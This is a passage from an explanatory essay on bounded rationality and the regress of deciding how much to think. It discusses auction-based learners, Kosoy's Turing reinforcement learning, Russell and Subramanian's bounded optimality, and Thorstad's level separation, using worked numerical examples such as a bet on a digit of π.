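Together, they rule out the self-confirming low rating of computing in the bet on π. With the payoffs divided by 30, the sure payment is worth 0.33, betting blind is worth 0.5 on average and computing first is worth 0.6. Suppose an agent has always bet blind and correctly estimated 0.5, while a hypothesis recommends computing first and promises 0.59. The agent must keep testing this hypothesis. If the digits are unpredictable, the tests bring 0.6 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test and the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. From some point on, the agent must estimate at least 0.59, and because it can't overestimate in the long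 run, it must also earn that much on average. The same argument works for any promise below 0.6, so the agent's average reward must approach 0.6.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises from that option, up to its total wealth. The agent takes the highest bidder's option and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

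Suppose a hypothesis with a wealth of 2 recommends betting blind and promises 0.9. If each win brought exactly the average of 0.5, its wealth would fall by 0.4 each time, to 1.6, 1.2 and then 0.8. It could then bid only 0.8, which would leave it with 0.5. A hypothesis that promised 0.59 for computing first, and had enough wealth to bid it, would then win instead.

Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance in every round, so that one with bad luck gets another chance. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, while the average amount given to all hypotheses per round must approach 0. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so its average overestimation also approaches 0.

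Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an allowance of 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the sure payment and promises 0.33, hypothesis 10 recommends computing first, and no other hypothesis bids more than 0.33. Hypothesis 10 starts with nothing and needs a wealth of a third to win its first test, which takes about 170 trillion rounds to accumulate. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), which also meets the requirements, it takes about 300. But hypotheses that promise too much also recover faster with the larger allowance. After 10,000 rounds, the average overestimation can be as high as 0.033, compared with 0.0016 for the smaller allowance.

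The designer has to settle this trade-off, and the agent never evaluates the result. The size of the allowances is therefore part of the boundary, along with the list of hypotheses, their order and the rules of the auction.

Testing needs far less computation than Hutter's proofs. If the running time of the hypotheses grows no faster than g(t), the agent's running time grows in proportion to g(t) × q(t), where q can increase as slowly as the designer likes because few hypotheses need to be active at first and the rest join later.

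The agent needs this extra time. If it could run within the same limit as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate what the agent would choose, recommend something else and promise 1. As long as the agent continued to have a choice and to estimate less than 1, this hypothesis would always promise more than the agent's estimate and never be tested. So an agent that considers every hypothesis within some limit on computing time must exceed that limit, and can't be one of its own hypotheses.

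### What the agent achieves, and when

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the limit, their agent earns on average at least as much as any option guarantees, provided that a hypothesis can quickly identify the option and its guaranteed payoff. The agent also earns at least the average payoff of an option whose results it can't predict, whether those results depend on real coin flips or on digits of π.

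These results hold even for a variant of the self-refuting option. In this variant, one option is worth 1 if the agent doesn't take it and 0 if it does, while another is always worth ½. The agent only needs a correct estimate for the option it takes, and it learns to take the one that is always worth ½.

The guarantee is weaker when two such agents play a game against each other. Each is guaranteed only the amount it could secure by a fixed choice against the worst possible opponent. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of these agents will play arbitrarily close to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Two of these agents could learn to cooperate almost always, or almost never.

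All this is true only in the long run, and the two conditions allow any behaviour for any finite number of rounds. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, no theory could tell an agent how to make the best use of, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. They don't formally prove this, but their own theory requires only that an agent learn to choose well over a long series of problems.

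The agent also considers only the reward in the current round. In the two-bit bet, it would assign no value to computing the first bit in a separate round, because the benefit comes later. It could learn to compute both bits only if "compute both, then choose" were a single option.

Testing can also be dangerous, because a hypothesis the agent has to test may recommend an irreversible action. As with Thompson sampling, an agent that ruined its prospects this way could still meet the standard.

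### A fixed core that learns to use a computer

AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed treating the agent's computer as part of its environment. In Turing reinforcement learning, a fixed program called the core learns by trial and error which acts lead to high rewards. The core interacts with the outside world and with a computer that can run any program. Starting a program is an act, and the program's output is an observation. In the bet on π, the core can run a program that finds the digit, just as it can place a bet, and it learns from the results whether running the program is worthwhile.

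The computer also lets the core prepare for situations before they arise. Suppose the rewards in the outside world follow a rule that a short but slow program can calculate. The core can learn the short program from a few observations, but the program runs too slowly to be useful when the core has to act. A much longer program may give the same answers quickly, but learning it from rewards alone would take a huge number of observations. The core can instead use idle time to run programs on its computer and learn that the two are equivalent, then use the fast one when it has to act.

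The core can value any computation that it runs on the computer, but it takes its own internal calculations and the expectations it starts with as given. Kosoy aims to prove a regret bound for the core rather than ask the core to justify itself.

Regret is how much less an agent earns than the best policy in some class would have. A regret bound limits this shortfall in every environment the agent is supposed to handle. Suppose a core has a bound of 5√T after T rounds of the bet on π, again with payoffs divided by 30. The best policy computes every digit and earns 0.6 per round. After 100 rounds, the core could be as much as 50 behind the best policy's 60. After 2,500 rounds, it can be at most 250 behind, so its expected earnings are at least 1,250, which is what betting blind would earn. After a million rounds, its average is at least 0.595. Unlike a result that holds only in the limit,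 such a bound indicates how long the agent needs to get close to the best policy.

The strength of the bound depends on which policies the core is compared with. In the original bet, a policy that already had the output of every program would average 20, and matching it would require logical omniscience. A policy that never used the computer would average 15, which is too easy to match. In later work on what Kosoy calls metacognitive agents, the comparison is with policies that can use the computer but must pay for it. The best of these averages 18.

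Oesterheld and colleagues object to regret as a test of rationality. In one of their examples, an agent takes the first of two options with probability p. That option pays ¼ + p/2, and the other always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns ¾ but could have had 1 by switching, so its regret is ¼. An agent that always takes the second earns only ¼ but has no regret. The objection works if regret is calculated by comparing the two options with p fixed, but not if it is calculated by comparing whole policies, because always taking the first option is then better by ½.

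### Traps, passwords and incomplete models

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) explains why AIXI has no regret bound over all computable environments. Suppose act A leads to permanently high rewards and act B to permanently low ones in one environment, and the reverse is true in another. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of doing well, and it can't undo its choice. Kosoy calls such irreversible situations traps. *Dimensional regret without resets* derives a regret bound for agents that can't restart their environment, but only for environments without traps.

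Learning can be very slow even without traps. If an agent must guess a 20-bit password and finds out about a mistake only by having to start again, it will need about half a million attempts on average. The environment is simple to describe because the password is so short, so a regret bound can't depend only on how complex the environment is and how quickly the agent can get from one situation to another.

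Programs are safer to experiment with than the outside world, because running one usually does no lasting harm beyond using up resources. A core could therefore learn about programs by trial and error even where learning about the world that way is too dangerous. Another approach is to give the agent mentors who know the dangers. An agent of the AIXI type can hand control to a mentor whenever it predicts a value below some threshold, and can learn from a mentor at other times, but less and less often. Its average shortfall compared with the best of its mentors then approaches 0. This avoids the problem of traps by comparing the agent with its mentors instead of with the best possible policy.

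Like Emmy, the agent can't have a complete model of a world that contains it, a problem Kosoy discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesianism therefore uses incomplete hypotheses, which describe some regularities and leave the rest unspecified. A hypothesis might specify how often a machine fails but not when. The agent then aims for the reward it can secure however the unspecified parts turn out.

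Kosoy has also sketched how such an agent could improve its own learning. A hypothesis that proves true should help the agent decide which more detailed hypotheses to consider next. The definition needs hypotheses of the form "the beliefs that this program describes are true", and those beliefs may also be about programs. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the definition has a fixed point, as it did for reflective oracles. The sketch describes what a self-improving learner should achieve but gives no algorithm for achieving it.

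Kosoy hopes that a bound for the core will lead to stronger guarantees for the core and computer together, but wrote in 2023 that most of the work on the wider programme remained to be done. Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism more promising the more he studies it. He prefers it to proposals that assign probabilities to the results of computations, because the best of these are claimed to beat every polynomial-time heuristic but take exponential time to run. But he doubts whether a theory built by finding algorithms and proving things about them can describe a superintelligent agent, which might have found better algorithms than its designers did. A regret bound shows how well a particular core learns to use its computer, but not whether the same machine could have run a better core.

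## Does judging the whole program instead of each decision avoid the regress?

A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does at least as well as every other. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian make running such a program the standard for a limited agent. They judge the program that produces all the agent's decisions, not each decision or computation by itself. An agent can meet the standard without knowing that it does, so it doesn't have to value its own thinking first.

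### The best program a machine can run

The standard is relative to a machine M and a range of environments E, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average utility of everything that happens in these environments when program l runs on M. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but because the number is finite, at least one must score best on average under tournament conditions.

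Perfect rationality, by contrast, requires the best act at every moment, whether or not any program could find it in time. A program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but lose on time. Optimal metareasoning requires the best sequence of computations for each decision, but leaves out the time the agent needs to choose those computations. Bounded optimality counts that time, because V depends on what happens in the world. A delay that makes the outcome worse lowers V, whether the program spent the time choosing a move or choosing what to compute.

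In an earlier version of the bet on π, computing the digit costs 2 or 12 with equal chance, and the agent can check the cost for 1. Suppose a small machine can run only four programs.

| Program | Average result |
|---|---|
| Bets blind | 15 |
| Always computes the digit | 13 |
| Checks the cost, then computes only if it is 2 | 15.5 |
| Spends another 1 on working out whether to check, then does the same | 14.5 |

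The program that checks the cost is bounded optimal. It reasons about the computation but not about that reasoning, so in this example an agent should go exactly one level above the computation. The program doesn't calculate the averages in the table, and it would do worse if it spent resources on them.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian also construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple kind of machine. Their main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several rules for reading postcodes, and a program is a list of rules to run in order. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine receives a signal called a herald. It then follows the most accurate rule that has finished.

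Their example uses three rules. The fast rule takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. Quality can be read as the share of letters a rule sends to the right bin. The herald is equally likely to come at any time in the first 10 seconds, and a letter counts as 0 if no rule has finished when the herald comes.

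| Program | When its results are ready | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 2 and 7 seconds | 0.25 |
| Fast, then slow | 2 and 9 seconds | 0.21 |

If the machine runs the fast rule and then the medium one, the herald comes between the two results half the time and after both 30% of the time. The average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as for the medium rule alone, and no other list does better. If the fast rule had a quality of 0.3, the pair would average 0.30 and beat any rule run alone, because the machine would more often have a usable answer when the herald came early. When the deadline is known, such a list has no advantage, and the best program is the most accurate single rule that finishes in time.

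Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter-sorting machine with 40 neural networks. The networks took from 1 to 40 seconds, and the slower ones were more accurate. At about six letters per minute, the best list of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on a measure that combined accuracy, speed and how few letters the machine rejected. The advantage grew when the time between letters varied more. The improvement needed no extra computing power, but the simulation assumed that the designer knew the accuracy of every network and the distribution of arrival times.

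### When nobody knows the deadline

The best list changes with the arrival times, and with the speed of the machine. To get more general results, Russell and Subramanian define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n) for every program l′

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, n is the environment's complexity, and V\* is the program's worst result in any environment of that complexity. So the program must do at least as well on the faster machine as any program does on the original one. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare the running times of sorting methods.

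One program can meet this standard for every possible deadline. It consists of a series of programs, the first good for a deadline of 1 second, the next for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. With the three rules for reading postcodes, it does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the fast rule for the 2-second deadline and again for the 4-second one, and runs the slow rule for the 8-second one.

To see how much faster the machine must be, suppose the herald comes after t seconds. One of the limits is at least t and less than 2t, and the program for that limit does at least as well as anything that takes only t seconds. The limits up to and including that one add up to less than 4t, so a machine four times as fast finishes that program by the time the herald comes. Doubling the limit each time is best for this argument. Tripling it would require a machine 4.5 times as fast, and multiplying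 it by ten would require one about 11 times as fast.

Russell and Subramanian prove that this universal program is asymptotically bounded optimal for any distribution of deadlines, provided it stops when the herald arrives. If the programs in the series are only asymptotically optimal, k is four times the largest constant any of them needs. The factor of four can matter in practice. In the example with three rules, the universal program averages 0.55 on a machine four times as fast, but only 0.16 on the original machine, where the best list averages 0.25.

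Some problems have no herald. If a taxi is waiting, each second costs money, and the universal program's results alone don't determine when it should stop. Russell and Subramanian therefore give it an aspiration level, the quality at which it stops. If time costs 0.05 per second, the slow rule is the best of the three, with a net value of 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, so the aspiration level is 0.7. To set this level, someone must first work out what quality the best program for that cost would achieve.

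### Letting the agent choose a machine

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, let the agent itself choose among programs, which they represent as Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computation. The utility depends on the machine's output and also on its complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory, the size of the machine, or how hard the machine is to find. The expected utility of a machine is

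Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, output, complexity)

where t is the input, s is everything else the agent is unsure about, and the sum covers all combinations of the two. The agent chooses the machine with the highest total. This does not have to mean subtracting a penalty from a payoff. In the version for games, *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a player may care only that its machine runs faster than its opponent's.

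In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent has to say whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but 10 is subtracted if the machine takes more than 2²⁰ steps, so a late correct answer is worth 0. Suppose the agent is sure that a certain test gives correct answers, but thinks it has only a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. Always running the test to the end is worth ⅔ × 10 = 6.67 on average. Running it but passing if it hasn't finished just before the deadline is worth ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 1 = 7. Like Lipman, they use impossible states to represent the agent's uncertainty about running times.

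They can also give a value to information that only makes a computation easier. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth 1,000,000 dollars, its combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. The agent's chance of opening the safe is one in 2²⁰, so trying is worth about 95 cents. If it learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination, so it is certain to open the safe. In the standard theory, those digits have no value, because they don't change the probability of any possible secret.

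Choices that look irrational one at a time can come from the best machine. Suppose an agent has to judge whether a defendant is guilty. Each piece of evidence points to the correct verdict 80% of the time. Reading a piece lowers the agent's utility by 0.05, and a correct verdict adds 1. If the agent starts with even odds, the best machine reads until the evidence for one verdict is two pieces ahead, then ignores the rest. A second agent starts out leaning towards guilt by the equivalent of one piece of evidence. If both receive one piece of evidence for guilt and then three for innocence, the second agent stops after the first piece and decides on guilt, while the first agent reads all four and decides on innocence. Halpern and Pass explain belief polarisation this way, and also why people give too much weight to first impressions.

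Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) point out in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* that if the agent in this framework chooses its machine after seeing the number, the best machine is one that prints the correct answer at once. Such a machine exists for every number, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. They therefore let the agent judge machines by its own beliefs about their accuracy and speed, or assume that it chooses before seeing the number.

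Russell and Subramanian's standard has the same difficulty, because it judges programs by how well they actually do. If the only environment were a single bet on a digit that happened to be even, the best program would gamble immediately and get 30. The standard becomes demanding only when one program has to handle many different bets. Whether an agent did well to compute a digit can therefore depend on bets it might have faced but didn't.

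Halpern and Pass can count the effort of finding a machine as part of its complexity. But the agent also has to compare the machines, and the model doesn't count the effort of doing so. Halpern and Pass also note that if the set of machines is infinite, there may be no best one.

### An agent that runs out of resources

Ortega and colleagues, who rejected metareasoning because of the regress, propose a model in which the agent doesn't choose its own balance between results and effort. It starts with habits, in the form of a probability p₀(a) for each act a. Deliberation changes these to new probabilities p(a), which maximise

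Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a))

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, which measures how much the agent's deliberation has changed its behaviour. The number β sets how easily the agent can change its behaviour.

The logarithm comes from a model of deliberation as random search. If a fraction q of the possibilities are acceptable, an agent that draws at random needs 1/q draws on average to find one. Ortega and colleagues require that narrowing eight possibilities to four and then to one take the same total effort as narrowing eight directly to one. They also require the effort to vary continuously with q and to increase as q gets smaller. Only a multiple of −log q meets these conditions.

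The solution is that p(a) is proportional to

p₀(a) × exp(βU(a))

Suppose there are two acts with utilities of 1 and 0, the agent is equally likely to take either at first, and β = ln 3. The first act gets a weight of ½ × 3 = 3/2 and the second a weight of ½ × 1 = ½, so the probabilities become ¾ and ¼. The expected utility is 0.75, and subtracting the penalty for deliberation leaves 0.63. Keeping the original probabilities would give 0.5, and always taking the better act would give 0.37 because the penalty is larger. When β is 0, the agent keeps its original probabilities, and as β increases, it becomes almost certain to take the better act.

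An agent can choose acts with these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an act at random according to its habits, accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − 1)), where 1 is the highest possible utility, and draws again if it rejects the act. In the example, it always accepts the better act and accepts the worse one a third of the time. It needs 1.5 draws on average and ends up with the better act ¾ of the time. The method also works with a million acts, because the number of draws depends on how common good acts are, not on how many acts there are. However, the agent must know β and the highest possible utility in advance.

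Ortega and colleagues argue that the agent avoids the regress because it only tries to maximise U. It improves its choice until it unexpectedly runs out of resources, then has to act on the best answer it has found. An outside observer can describe the result as a compromise between utility and the resources used in deliberation, but the agent never calculates this compromise.

For example, suppose an agent draws one of the two acts at random, with replacement, and checks its utility. After two draws something interrupts it, and it takes the better of the acts it has seen. It misses the better act only if both draws give the worse one, so it takes the better act with probability ¾. An observer would conclude that it maximises the formula with β = ln 3, although the agent has never used β. With three draws, the probability would be 7/8 and the observer would infer β = ln 7.

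This match doesn't hold in general. With three equally likely acts, an agent that takes the better of two draws chooses the best, middle and worst act with probabilities of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. These probabilities depend only on the order of the utilities, whereas the formula's depend on how far apart the utilities are. So the formula describes some interrupted agents correctly and others only roughly. Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number, β, can represent every limit on an agent's deliberation, and they say it is unknown exactly how their cost relates to computing time or memory.

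The argument also works only if something other than the agent ends the deliberation. A deadline can do this, but in the bet on π the agent decides whether to pay 2 for the digit. If it can stop at any time, it still has to either choose when to stop or follow a rule it hasn't evaluated.

### Who finds the program?

Someone or something has to find a bounded-optimal program, even if the program itself doesn't, and the program's score doesn't count the resources used in the search. In the earlier table, the best program earns 0.5 more per bet than betting blind. If a designer put in effort worth 100 to find it, the program would have to place 200 bets to make up for that effort. The designer also has to decide how long to search without knowing what the search will find, and can ask how much effort to put into that decision, so the designer faces the regress instead of the agent.

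Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, describe tools that take over part of a designer's search. Given a data set, such a tool looks for a good learning method and good settings for it. It has to train a model to judge each candidate, so it needs a time limit and rules for using the time. One tool first tries methods that did well on earlier data. Another decides when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones. These decisions also use resources, and Hüllermeier and colleagues suspect that existing tools don't make them in a provably optimal way.

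The search can take little computation. With 40 networks, the mail sorter has about a trillion possible lists, even counting only those that run from the least to the most accurate network. Russell and Subramanian's method builds the best list step by step and needs at most about 1.3 million comparisons, which is little work for a machine that will sort letters for years. But the method becomes slow if the running times are very large numbers. John Binder showed that if a method can get information about the deadlines only by looking up the probability of one at a time, it sometimes needs exponentially many lookups.

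Even for a small machine, the best program can be much harder to find than a good one. Halpern and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe act worth 0 and a risky one worth 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. It receives unreliable signals about the times, but only while it takes the risky act. Its only memory is which of a few numbered states it is in. The researchers couldn't work out the best program for a given number of states, but they found a simple one that moves up a state after a strong good signal and down after a strong bad one. In the lowest state, it takes the safe act but occasionally tries the risky one again. With five states, it averaged more than 0.4 in a test where an agent that always knew whether times were good or bad would get 0.5.

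One reply to the objection is that the designer does the search, so the agent doesn't have to. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent and say that it defines the designer's problem. The designer may have much more time and computing power than the agent, and can use one program in thousands of machines. This explains how an agent can behave well without an endless series of valuations, but not how a designer with limited resources should decide when to stop searching.

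Evolution can also produce programs, without anything having to estimate whether further search is worthwhile. The burden of this search falls on the organisms that die or fail to reproduce. But selection only favours programs that do better than the rivals they meet, so a better program may never appear.

Learning gives a more definite guarantee. Russell and Subramanian consider a designer who learns from experience which rules to give a machine like the mail sorter. If each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is off by at most 0.01, the resulting program is at most 0.04 worse than the best one (0.02 + 2 × 0.01). However, the learning takes place outside the agent, and the comparison leaves out the resources it uses.

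If the agent does the learning itself, V includes what it loses while learning, and the bounded-optimal program is the one that learns and acts best over the agent's whole life. V then accounts for all the agent's own thinking, but something still has to find this program before the agent can run it. Russell and Subramanian expect that an agent too small to hold a lasting solution would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

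### What should the agent compute next?

Defenders of bounded optimality can also reply that it is a standard for judging agents and doesn't tell them how to decide. Read this way, it creates no regress, because a program can be bounded optimal even if nobody ever compares it with the others, just as a chess move can be the best one even if no player can prove it. But Russell and Subramanian also recommend bounded optimality as a goal for people who build AI systems, and those people do have to search for programs.

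The standard gives little help to an agent that is deciding whether to compute a digit. To do what the bounded-optimal program would do, the agent would first have to work out what that is. In the earlier table, an agent that spends 1 on working out whether to check the cost gets 14.5 on average, which is less than it would get by betting blind. So trying to apply the standard can make an agent fall short of it. An agent that already runs the best program doesn't need the guidance, and one that runs a worse program may be unable to switch.

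The universal program comes closer to an answer, because it tells an agent what to compute next without estimating what the computation is worth. The agent works through the series of doubling limits and acts on its best result when the herald announces the deadline. If it has an optimal program for each limit, it does at least as well as any program would on a machine a quarter as fast. But this works only if something announces the deadline or someone supplies an aspiration level. The bet on π has neither, so the agent must still decide whether computing the digit is worth it.

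## Is it rational to stop thinking without having valued the stopping?

If thinking were free, the agent in the bet on π could compute every digit, collect 20 on average, and work through as many levels as it liked without losing anything. But wherever it stopped, it would still rely on something, such as the rule that an option with a higher average is better. Any justification for that rule would rely on another rule, which would need justifying in turn. So a regress of justification would remain even without the regress of costs. A real agent has to stop because thinking uses up resources, and when it stops, it relies on a last step it hasn't examined. What could make that step rational?

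### Acting without planning first

Ryle used his argument about prior planning in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack what he took to be a common picture of intelligent behaviour, in which a chess player plays well by first going over the relevant rules and maxims in his head and then following them. But going over maxims can also be done well or badly. A player might, for instance, recall ones that are irrelevant to the position. If doing anything intelligently required planning it intelligently first, he would have to plan what to recall, then plan that planning, and so on without end, so he would never move a piece.

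*Proto Regress Argument Schemas* (Wieland, 2010) gives a general form for regresses like this one: a problem, a proposed solution, and a premise that the solution works only if someone solves a similar problem first. The regress depends on this order, because an agent that decides how to decide only when that seems useful can start whenever it likes.

Ryle attacked intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts. Cath (2013), in *Regarding a Regress*, argues that no regress argument refutes this view. One such argument assumes that people have to contemplate a fact before they can use their knowledge of it. But someone leaving a room knows that turning the knob opens the door and uses that knowledge without pausing to think about it. The question of stopping doesn't depend on whether intellectualism is true, because an agent can stop skilfully without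 first considering a rule for stopping, even if the skill consists in knowing one.

Smith asked whether there is a regress problem at all. Ryle's argument gives some reason to think there isn't, because it removes the requirement to plan before every act. But it doesn't show when stopping is rational, since an unplanned act can still be irrational, as when a gambler stakes his savings on a whim.

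### Stopping when the result is good enough

The social theorist Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that an agent should decide, at some level, to stop deliberating and act. According to Thorstad, Elster thought the agent should do this by satisficing and that this would be fully rational. Satisficing is Simon's method of setting an aspiration level, looking at options one at a time and taking the first that reaches it.

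Suppose an agent facing the bet on π considers the sure payment (10), then betting blind (15), then computing first (18). With an aspiration level of 9, it takes the sure payment. With a level of 12 it bets blind, and with 16 it computes the digit. With 19, no option is good enough, and the agent keeps looking until it lowers the level. But as with the universal program, someone or something has to set the aspiration level, which is Thorstad's reply to Elster. He adds that the agent also needs an order in which to examine options and a way to adjust its level when it learns something new. People often deliberate about these things, and when they ask how to deliberate about them, they face a higher-order decision.

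Elster could answer that an agent can start with an aspiration level without choosing it. Thorstad agrees that agents should act without further deliberation at some level, but he says this claim needs an argument, because an agent that acts without deliberating isn't guaranteed to do even satisfactorily.

Satisficing can also be a standard for judging acts instead of a method for finding them. The philosopher Michael Slote suggested in 1984 that an act is right if it is good enough, even if another would be better. Thorstad uses the term "the way of weakening" for this kind of answer, which relaxes the standards of rationality for limited agents. It suits a shopper who might otherwise spend half an hour finding the best bottle of vinegar. But it permits too much. Slote imagines someone who sells her house for a price she finds satisfactory, although she could get more with no extra delay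 or risk. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational, since the seller could at least give it to charity.

He also points out that people who learn they booked the wrong hotel or borrowed too much often want to undo the decision. They may defend how they deliberated, but they don't defend the decision itself as good enough.

### The bat and the ball

Simon held that behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so an act's rationality depends on the thinking behind it. Thorstad calls this "the way of indirection" and says that most researchers on bounded rationality accept it. He describes a satisficer who wants a hotel room for less than 150 dollars, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. She rejects an excellent room for 100 dollars because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory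 one near the top of her price range. If satisficing was a rational way to look for a room, the way of indirection implies that the booking was rational too.

Thorstad's main objection uses a puzzle from the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many highly intelligent people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People who get it wrong seem to replace "a dollar more than the ball" with "a dollar", which makes the arithmetic easy.

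These people seem to notice the risk of a mistake, though psychologists first thought they weren't monitoring their own reasoning. Later experiments compared puzzles of this kind with versions that have no tempting wrong answer. People took longer over the tempting versions and felt less sure of their answers.

People who get the puzzle wrong may still be right not to check their quick answer. Suppose a full calculation takes effort worth 1, a wrong answer loses 10, and calculating always gives the right answer. Checking is then worthwhile only if the quick answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Someone who correctly senses a 5% chance of error should let the quick answer stand, even though it will be wrong one time in twenty. To catch every mistake, they would have to check every answer. People tend not to make the mistake when the puzzle has different numbers, and Thorstad takes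 this as a sign that they generally let few wrong answers through.

On his account, people who answer 10 cents control their reasoning rationally, but the reasoning they allow is irrational, and so are the belief it leads to and any small wager they might make on the answer. The way of indirection is incompatible with this, because it implies that if the control is rational, so are the reasoning, the belief and the wager.

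Defenders of indirection could reply that the wager on the ball is merely mistaken, like a blind bet on a digit of π that loses. Savage's example makes this reply harder to dismiss, because someone who bets on a digit of π also knows everything needed to work out the answer, and would withdraw a losing bet after doing so. If the wager on the ball is irrational because the right answer follows from what the person knows, then every losing blind bet is irrational, even if computing the digit costs more than the prize. Anyone who treats the two cases differently has to say how much reasoning an agent may skip before its act counts as irrational. A few seconds of arithmetic and a million steps of computation probably fall on different sides of that line, but separating acts from deliberation doesn't tell us where to draw it.

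### A separate verdict at each level

Thorstad's own answer is "level separation". An act is rational if no other act has a higher expected utility, and the same test applies separately to methods of deliberating and to ways of controlling deliberation. The time and effort spent thinking count when judging the method, but not when judging the act. Unlike the way of weakening, level separation still requires choosing the best option, so the house seller should ask for more.

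The verdicts can differ. Suppose computing the digit of π takes too much effort to be worthwhile, so the agent can only gamble for an average of 15 or take a sure payment, which is 10 in nine bets out of ten and 17 in the other. The agent always sees the amount, but comparing it with the gamble takes effort worth 1. Always comparing first would give the agent an average of 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 17 − 1 = 14.2, which is less than the 15 it gets by always gambling. So it gambles every time, but before each bet it puts effort worth 0.5 into reconsidering this habit, and always decides to keep it. Suppose that in one of these bets the sure payment is 17, and the agent gambles as usual.

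| Level | What the agent does | Best alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Gambles, for 15 | Take the 17 | Irrational |
| Deliberation | Follows its habit, for 15 on average | Compare first, for 14.2 | Rational |
| Control of deliberation | Reconsiders the habit, for 14.5 on average | Don't reconsider, for 15 | Irrational |

This approach deals with the regress by treating each level at which an agent can choose as a separate decision problem. According to Thorstad, on many views these are only the first few levels, because people can't respond to considerations at higher ones. Even if an agent could deliberate at the twelfth level, its best option there may be to do nothing, since deliberating would take too much effort and be too unreliable. Each problem has its own answer, so the agent doesn't need a single solution to all of them, such as the best option on Lipman's complete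 list.

The agent doesn't need an elaborate model of its own thinking either. According to an increasingly popular view in psychology, people control their deliberation largely through feelings that arise as they think, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something is wrong. Responding to a feeling takes far less effort than analysing how one reached an answer.

An agent can therefore stop rationally without having valued the stopping. In the example, the best option at the third level is not to reconsider the habit, whether or not the agent has ever worked that out.

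Judging levels separately is common outside decision theory too. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes someone investigating a conspiracy theory. The investigation may be a waste of time, but it can still be done well or badly, depending on whether the person follows reliable sources and weighs the counterevidence.

Judging each level separately gives no single verdict on the agent. The agent in the table can't be rational at every level, because following the rational habit leads it to take an irrational gamble. Thorstad would say that this describes the case correctly, and that an overall verdict would hide what went wrong. Bounded optimality gives a single score, which is 14.5 for this agent and 15 for one that never reconsiders, but that score doesn't identify the bad act on the day when the payment was 17.

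Sometimes other people have to act on a single verdict about whether someone was rational. Thorstad describes a mother who is so busy working out how to pay for food and electricity that she takes on a loan she can't repay, and her family loses its home. She divided her attention as well as she could, but still made a bad decision. Suppose the state houses people unless they became homeless through their own irrational choices. She gets help only if the state judges how she divided her attention rather than her choice to take the loan. Thorstad thinks philosophers should usually give the rationality of procedures at least as much emphasis as the rationality of acts, which favours helping her. But this claim about which verdict matters doesn't follow from judging the levels separately.

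### Norms that apply to agents who doubt them

The verdicts in the table don't depend on what the agent believes about its habit, so they resemble what philosophers call external norms, which apply to people whatever they believe about those norms. An internal norm applies only to people who believe it, or at least believe its description of their situation. Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that the regress of justification forces us to accept at least one external norm.

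Tarsney's argument concerns people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose someone gives 40% credence to a theory that recommends keeping a promise, and 30% to each of two theories that recommend breaking it. They will keep the promise if they follow the most likely theory, but break it if they do whatever is most likely to be right, since breaking it has a 60% chance of being right. Someone who is unsure which of these policies to adopt needs a norm for choosing between them, and may doubt that norm as well. If every norm applies only to people who believe it, a person with doubts at every level has no norm to act on and cannot choose rationally. Tarsney makes the argument first for agents that can reason without limit, so it doesn't depend on the time or effort that thinking takes.

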